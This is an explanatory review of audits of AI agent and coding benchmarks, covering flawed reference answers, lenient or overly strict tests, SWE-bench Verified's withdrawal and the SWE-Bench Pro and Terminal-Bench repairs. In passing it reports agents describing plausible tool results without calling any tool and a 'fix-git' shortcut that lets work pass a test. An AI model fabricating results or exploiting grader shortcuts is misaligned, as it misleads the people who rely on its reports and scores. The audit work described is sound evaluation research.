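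Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared graders with people on a larger scale. They used four established benchmarks, including LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas, which give agents large collections of tools. Three experts reviewed one run on each of 496 tasks and settled their disagreements by adjudication. The 95 tasks from LiveMCPBench are that benchmark's full set, but the researchers do not say how they chose the other tasks or who wrote any of them.

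| Benchmark | How it grades | Runs | Grader and experts disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Final database and checks on the reply | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | A model looks for required claims | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Matches function calls and final state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | A model judges the run | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
| Total | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

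These are wrong verdicts rather than flawed tasks, and a task can get a wrong verdict without being flawed or be flawed without getting one. LiveMCPBench's judge generates new criteria every time it grades a task. Over 23 complete runs with the same setup, the agent's score varied from 57.9% to 76.8%, so some of the 29 disagreements might disappear in another run. A wrong reference answer causes a disagreement only when the agent gets the right answer. Vaghasiya and colleagues tested one agent per benchmark, and a stronger one might have exposed more wrong reference answers.

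The experts' verdicts can be wrong too. The review took 89 hours, or 10.8 minutes per run, which is under four minutes per expert if all three read every run. In one run, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without returning anything. The grader passed the run because the database was unchanged, and the paper counts this as an undeserved success. But the reference end state was also unchanged, so the intended outcome may have been no return.

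Vaghasiya and colleagues also use the audit to argue for their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, whose grader agreed with experts in 401 of 420 runs. The tasks and most of the agents differed from those in the audit, so this is weak evidence that the Tool-Veritas grader is better.

### Reference answers that contradict the request

One of the audit's examples is a task with a clear fault that no one would find by reading the request alone. A user wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The grader failed it for not mentioning 1628, a total that includes reservations the user was cancelling.

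*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found that in 360 of 945 tasks (38%), the request contradicted the reference, a stored sequence of the tool calls that the agent should make. The tasks use simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Scripts wrote them by filling templates with random values, without a language model.

The main cause was a programming mistake in which a script drew a random value for the request, then drew a new one for the correct tool call instead of reusing the first. In an invented example, the script fills in the template "Give me the forecast for [city] for the next [n] days" with 5 but stores a tool call for 3 days. Other scripts ignored conditions such as "if it is in stock", or stored the same placeholder call every time. The most common contradictions concerned which product the user meant (96 tasks), how many days the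 forecast should cover (91), which tools to call (58) and when the appointment was (57).

In the invented example, the request is clear, the forecast tool works, and a solver can easily give the right answer. The stored call is valid, so a program that checks whether it runs would approve it. The fault appears only when someone compares the two numbers. Even this comparison can miss the fault in a small sample, because the two random draws sometimes match. If the script draws from seven equally likely values, about one task in seven will have the correct reference by luck.

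Gurram found the contradictions with a program rather than human reviewers. The program has a separate parser for each of 38 templates to extract the values from the request, and it uses the simulated tools to work out anything that depends on the data, such as which of two products is cheaper. This works well because all requests from one template have the same form, and correcting the template's script fixes every task made from it. Requests written freely by a language model don't share a form, so a person or another model has to do the comparison.

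Scoring agents against the stored calls instead of the corrected ones lowered their pooled accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%. The ranking of the seven models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90, which corresponds to one pair swapping positions. A developer who checked only whether the ranking was plausible could easily miss the problem.

People can also agree on a wrong verdict if they lack the right evidence. In the same project, three annotators judged 100 runs with only a short description of the task as a reference, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". They were unanimous on 91. On 85 of the runs, Gurram could compare their majority verdict with that of a program that had the expected tool results, and the verdicts differed on 18. One person then checked those 18 runs against the correct tool results and agreed with the program on 16 and with neither side on two. In eight of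 the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without calling any tool.

A contradiction can also come from the rules behind a task. Abichandani and colleagues checked the rules their pipeline extracted against the original policy documents and found 4 of 74 wrong, all in the airline setting. Under one of these rules, a passenger's bags must not exceed the free allowance, but the policy allows extra bags for $50 each. An assertion based on that rule would fail an agent that correctly sold an extra bag. Checking the task against the database would not reveal the error, because every fact in the task could be correct.

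### How COBA checks the links between parts

COBA (component-based benchmark auditing), the checker in *AgentSuite*, looks for contradictions like these. It divides a task into the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. Its developers sorted common benchmark problems by the parts they affect, and COBA checks for those problems using fixed rules and model review. Tu and colleagues, whose BenchGuard also compares the parts of a task, describe COBA as the work closest to their own.

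The flaws that other studies found show what each comparison could catch:

- **Request and expected actions.** The request asks for a five-day forecast, but the stored call is for three days. A fixed rule can compare the numbers if it knows where to find them.
- **Request and tools.** The task requires an eligibility check, but no available tool can perform it. Liu and colleagues made some of their altered tasks this way.
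- **Tools and environment.** A tool does not do what its description promises. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, an audit of benchmark tools, gives an example from MedAgentBench, where a function that should write to medical records changes nothing. A checker would have to call the function and look at the records afterwards.
- **Expected actions and scoring.** The user wants to book a flight and update the passenger's details, but the assertions never mention the update. Finding this omission requires a model or a person to compare the assertions with everything the user asked for.

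The public summary of *AgentSuite* reports that COBA "closely matches expert human reviewers" on widely used benchmarks, but it gives no agreement figure. A high overall percentage would be weak evidence that COBA finds flaws. On the 40 pairs that outsiders reviewed for AgentAbstain, a checker that approved everything would agree with the majority 92.5% of the time and find none of the flaws. COBA's recall, which tests on known defects measure, and its false-alarm rate would be more useful.

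### Why the rates differ so widely

Established benchmarks can also have high rates of flawed tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems, including wrong answer keys, contradictions with the airline's policy and ambiguous descriptions. Some of the tasks Princeton HAL left out of its cleaned version refer to past dates, which makes the requested action impossible.

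| Study | Who or what wrote the tasks | Who checked them | What the rate counts | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Language models | Three authors | Pairs that a majority called flawed | 1% of 100 |
| | | Three outsiders | The same | 7.5% of 40 |
| Vaghasiya and colleagues | Not stated | Three experts | Runs with a wrong verdict | 18.5% of 496 |
| Gurram | Scripts with templates | A program | Tasks whose stored calls contradict the request | 38% of 945 |
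| Princeton HAL | Not stated | Not stated | Tasks with any known problem | 48% of 50 |
| Abichandani and colleagues | Language models | Not stated | "Successful" runs not confirmed as correct | 50% of 20 |

Different definitions of a flaw probably explain much of the spread. Most of Gurram's 360 contradictory tasks would pass AgentAbstain's test for a sound request, because the request is clear and the tools can carry it out. AgentAbstain could hardly have that kind of flaw. For tasks that only involve providing information, its grader checks whether the agent went ahead or objected, not whether the answer is right, so these tasks have no answer key that could be wrong.

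Filtering before human review also matters. The AgentAbstain pairs had already gone through model review, tool-call replay and three rounds of human-guided repairs. The *EDGEGEN* tasks had passed only the pipeline's own check. Gurram audited stored calls that apparently nobody had compared with the requests before. The τ-bench tasks have been public for a long time, so more people have had a chance to find their flaws.

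Reviewing a sample of runs can also give a much lower error rate than reviewing the tasks. If half the tasks in a benchmark had flaws, but each flaw caused a wrong verdict in only one run out of five, graders and experts would disagree on 10% of runs. Sampling only failed runs can raise the rate, since flawed tasks tend to be overrepresented among them.

There is less evidence that it matters whether reviewers are authors or outsiders. Only Liu and colleagues tried both, but the two groups reviewed different pairs, and the outsiders reviewed theirs after the authors had made repairs. A better test would give both groups the same tasks, straight from the automated checks, and have them work out the answer before seeing the reference. It would also need a larger sample, because three flawed pairs out of 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 20%. Narrowing that to about three percentage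 points either way would take roughly 300 tasks, or 54 hours at the 10.8 minutes per run that Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed.

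## Audits of coding benchmarks already in use

Human reviews of machine-written tasks have been small, but those of coding benchmarks, whose tasks come from software repositories or were written by hand, have been much larger. Engineers and automated checkers examined the same tasks, sometimes hundreds in one audit, so these reviews better show how often the checkers' flags are right. In most of the audits, however, nobody reviewed the tasks that the checkers passed.

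### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real bug report and grades its code with hidden tests taken from the original fix. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers had already screened the tasks, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500 of the original 1,699.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. One is an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the 82 had tests that require something the bug report leaves out. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the report doesn't mention, so a correct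 fix that uses any other name fails.

The other reason is that the models' training data included the tasks. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some tasks. This exposure also makes a successful rollout weaker evidence that a task is solvable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django.

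The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks that a good solver keeps failing are more likely to be flawed. But the 82 flawed tasks are already 16% of the 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. The audit left out the other 362 tasks, which probably include most of the tests that accept wrong code.

### How OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Less than five months later, in July 2026, it retracted that advice after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first read each task's instruction and tests, along with models' earlier attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews then examined those 286 in parallel:

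- Investigator agents built on Codex had access to each task's code and environment. They could run the tests, study why models had failed, and check whether nearby code settled a detail that the instruction left out. After several independent repeats, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review called 200 tasks broken.
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the pipeline's analysis, and they escalated disagreements. The engineers called 249 tasks broken.

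The count of 200 depends partly on a researcher's judgment, so it doesn't show what the agents would have decided alone. The engineers' count isn't fully independent of the pipeline, since they could consult its analysis before settling on a label.

The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

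OpenAI sorted the problems into four main categories: overly strict tests, instructions that leave out requirements, tests that check too little, and misleading instructions. It reports that when the agent-assisted review put a task in a category, the engineers' judgments overlapped with it 74% of the time. The engineers could choose several categories for one task, which makes some overlap more likely. The figure measures agreement on what is wrong with a task, not on whether it is broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported only that both sides agreed in 74% of cases.

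OpenAI doesn't report how often the two reviews agreed on whether a task was broken, but the counts limit the possible range. If the 249 tasks the engineers called broken include all 200 from the other review, the two agreed on 237 of the 286 tasks (83%). If the lists overlap as little as possible, they agreed on 163 (57%). The true figure is probably near the top of this range, because "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task.

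### The 445 tasks that nobody reviewed

The filter did not flag the other 445 tasks, and neither review covered them. By the engineers' standard, 87% of the filter's flags were right (249 of 286), but that percentage would be the same however many of the unflagged tasks were flawed. The table shows what the audit would have missed at several hypothetical defect rates.

| Broken share of the 445 | Broken tasks in total | Share of the benchmark | Filter's recall |
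| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 249 | 34% | 100% |
| 5% | 271 | 37% | 92% |
| 10% | 294 | 40% | 85% |
| 20% | 338 | 46% | 74% |

In effect, OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken uses the first row, which is unlikely to be right. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two models read each task's instruction and tests, and flagged the task only if both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. This method caught 89% of 112 tasks known to be overly strict and wrongly flagged 4% of 94 known to be sound. On SWE-Bench Pro it flagged 258 tasks for this one type of flaw, slightly more than the engineers' total for all types. But the known sound tasks all came from SWE-bench Verified, so the false-alarm rate on SWE-Bench Pro could be higher. The standard is also strict, because a task counts as flawed even if most developers would make the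 choice that the tests expect.

Lenient tests are another likely gap. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit by Claude of 100 randomly chosen tasks, in which lenient tests were the most common issue. One task requires a website to let people register with an invitation token and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Because the sample was random, it could include tasks like this that models usually pass. The post gives no overall count, though, and most of the verdicts came from a model.

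The best evidence comes from a repair project that reviewed every task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes several rounds of work on the same 731 tasks. In the third round, one model-based audit compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference solution, and another examined why agents had failed. Together, the audits flagged 200 tasks, coincidentally the same number as OpenAI's agent-assisted review. Engineers checked every flag and rejected those on 45 tasks.

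A final review then covered the whole set, including the 531 tasks that neither audit had flagged. The published counts imply that 323 of these (61%) were edited individually. Most of those edits changed only grading files, for example to stop a script from running unrelated tests, and an edit doesn't prove that the task was unfair. But at least 77 of the 531 (15%) needed a change because the tests enforced something the instruction did not state, such as an exact string or an ordering. This number is more surprising because the tasks had been through an earlier round of audit and repair.

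### Terminal-Bench 2.0 and its corrected version

*Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with human-written solutions. Both people and models had reviewed the tasks, but users filed more than 50 reports of defects within months.

Buchanan and colleagues built a pipeline to diagnose such problems. One agent collects evidence from the task files, earlier rollouts and user reports. A second names the type of defect and proposes a repair, and a third challenges that finding and reruns the reference solution. Maintainers make the final decision. Some tasks break when a software package or website changes after release. Cheaper models often disagreed about which tasks had this problem, but the rerun reveals it when a reference solution that used to pass now fails.

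The corrected version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, changed 28 tasks. In 16 of them the instruction did not match the grader, outside changes had broken 12, and eight allowed too little memory, time or other resources. (Some had more than one defect.) The pipeline discovered only some of the 28 itself. The company Z.ai had already corrected 11, public reports and proposed fixes covered five, and 14 were new, with two tasks in more than one group. In a test without web search, so that it could not look up those reports, the pipeline had 57.1% precision and 71.4% recall against the final list, which works out to 35 flagged tasks, 20 of them among the 28. These figures somewhat overstate the pipeline's accuracy because its own findings had helped to determine the list, but some of the 15 extra flags may be real defects that the maintainers did not fix.

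Terminal-Bench (2026) reported, when it released the new version of the benchmark, that scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, with the largest gain for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Five tasks produced about 63% of the total change in pass rates, because their graders had been rejecting correct work. On one of these, `polyglot-c-py`, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. Some repairs lowered scores. In `overfull-hbox`, a broken setup had left the grader without the correct text to compare against, so it accepted work that the repaired grader rejects. The pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

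The new ranking had a correlation of 0.958 with the old one, where 1 means an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. But agents of very different ability will keep roughly the same order under almost any reasonable set of tasks, so the stable ranking is weak evidence that the defects were harmless.

### Why 15 flagged tasks and 28 repaired tasks are different counts

An earlier audit on the forum LessWrong, in which Opus 4.5 caught the `fix-git` shortcut, flagged 15 of the same 89 tasks. Opus 4.5 read each task's instruction, files, reference solution and tests, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the instruction. Of these 15 tasks, it gave 14 a 3 and one a 2. The person running the audit reviewed the 15 ratings, judged two wrong, and lacked the expertise to judge three others. So between 10 and 13 of the flags were right.

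The 15 tasks in this audit are one model's flags before any review, while the 28 are tasks that maintainers decided to change, so these counts don't show that the audit found about half of the defective tasks. The 15 should be compared with the 35 raw flags from Buchanan and colleagues' pipeline, and the 10 to 13 confirmed problems with the 28.

The two audits also checked for different problems. A rating of test coverage can reveal graders that accept bad work, but it isn't meant to detect changed packages or tasks with too little memory. Opus 4.5 must have given at least 13 of the 28 repaired tasks a 4 or 5, and many of those ratings may have been reasonable.

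The later project also did not include everything the earlier one found. In `regex-log`, the reference solution accepts some IP addresses that the instruction rules out, and the tests include no such address. Opus 4.5 flagged this task, but it is not among the 28 tasks. The maintainers now expect to keep finding problems. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks, some after reports from users.

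### A random sample of approved tasks

In OpenAI's two audits and the one on LessWrong, people systematically reviewed only the tasks that a filter, a model's rating or a solver's failures had singled out. This shows how many of those tasks are flawed, but not how many flawed tasks the selection missed, however many engineers review each one.

To measure false approvals, reviewers need to examine a random sample of the tasks that the checker passed. Suppose that OpenAI's engineers had also reviewed 100 of the 445 unflagged tasks and found 10 of them broken. About 45 of the 445 would then be broken (plausible range 25 to 78), and the filter would have missed about 15% of all the broken tasks in the benchmark (9% to 24%). Dan and colleagues' engineers needed 404 hours to judge the flags on 200 tasks, or about two hours per task, so reviewing each task in a sample of 100 once might take 200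 hours.

Reviewers should not know which tasks the checker approved, because knowing could make them less suspicious. The simplest way to hide this is to mix approved and flagged tasks in one batch. Reviewers should also work out the answer before seeing the reference, and test the grader with both correct and incorrect solutions.

A purely random sample can be inefficient when flaws are concentrated in a few places. On SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of them had. Reviewers could therefore divide the approved tasks into groups by pass rate and sample more heavily from the groups that solvers usually fail. The estimated number of false approvals is then

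Σ Nₕ × dₕ / nₕ,

where group h has Nₕ approved tasks, and reviewers find dₕ flawed ones in a random sample of nₕ. They still have to sample the tasks that solvers usually pass, because most graders that accept wrong work will be there.

Buchanan and colleagues ran their pipeline on 34 tasks chosen at random from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks, and the Harbor team reviewed all 34 by hand. The pipeline flagged 14 tasks, and the team confirmed 12 of them. The team also found three defects the pipeline had missed: a wrong reference answer, a grader whose result could vary between runs, and a question with two plausible answers. If these defects were in three different unflagged tasks, 3 of the 20 unflagged tasks (15%) were flawed. With so few tasks, the true rate could be from about 5% to 36%.

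*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audits SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks from software repositories. Two models judged every condition in each task's main tests and cleared the tasks in which neither saw a problem. The researchers then took 79 cleared tasks at random and had agents write and run alternative fixes. One task had a test that rejects correct work, and the models disagreed about a second. This suggests that 1% to 3% of cleared tasks have such a test, though the same models did both checks and could have missed the same flaws twice. Two of the researchers also judged 30 test conditions from approved tasks by hand, without knowing the models' verdicts. One considered three of them unfair, and the other considered one unfair. These were the conditions that failing solutions broke most often, so the share of unfair conditions is probably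 lower among the rest.

Both of those checks looked only for tests that are too strict. Zhang and colleagues then checked 512 of the audited tasks for wrong solutions that had passed, and confirmed that at least 26% of the distinct passing solutions were wrong. Of the 432 tasks with a passing solution, 224 had at least one that was wrong. An audit can therefore miss very few tests that are too strict and still approve hundreds of tasks whose tests are too loose, so each type of flaw needs to be counted separately in a sample.

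The same method works for machine-written tasks, and the number of tasks reviewers need to check hardly depends on how many a pipeline produces. If they find no flaws in 100 randomly chosen tasks, the flawed share is probably below 3%, whether the pipeline accepted 4,000 tasks or 400,000.
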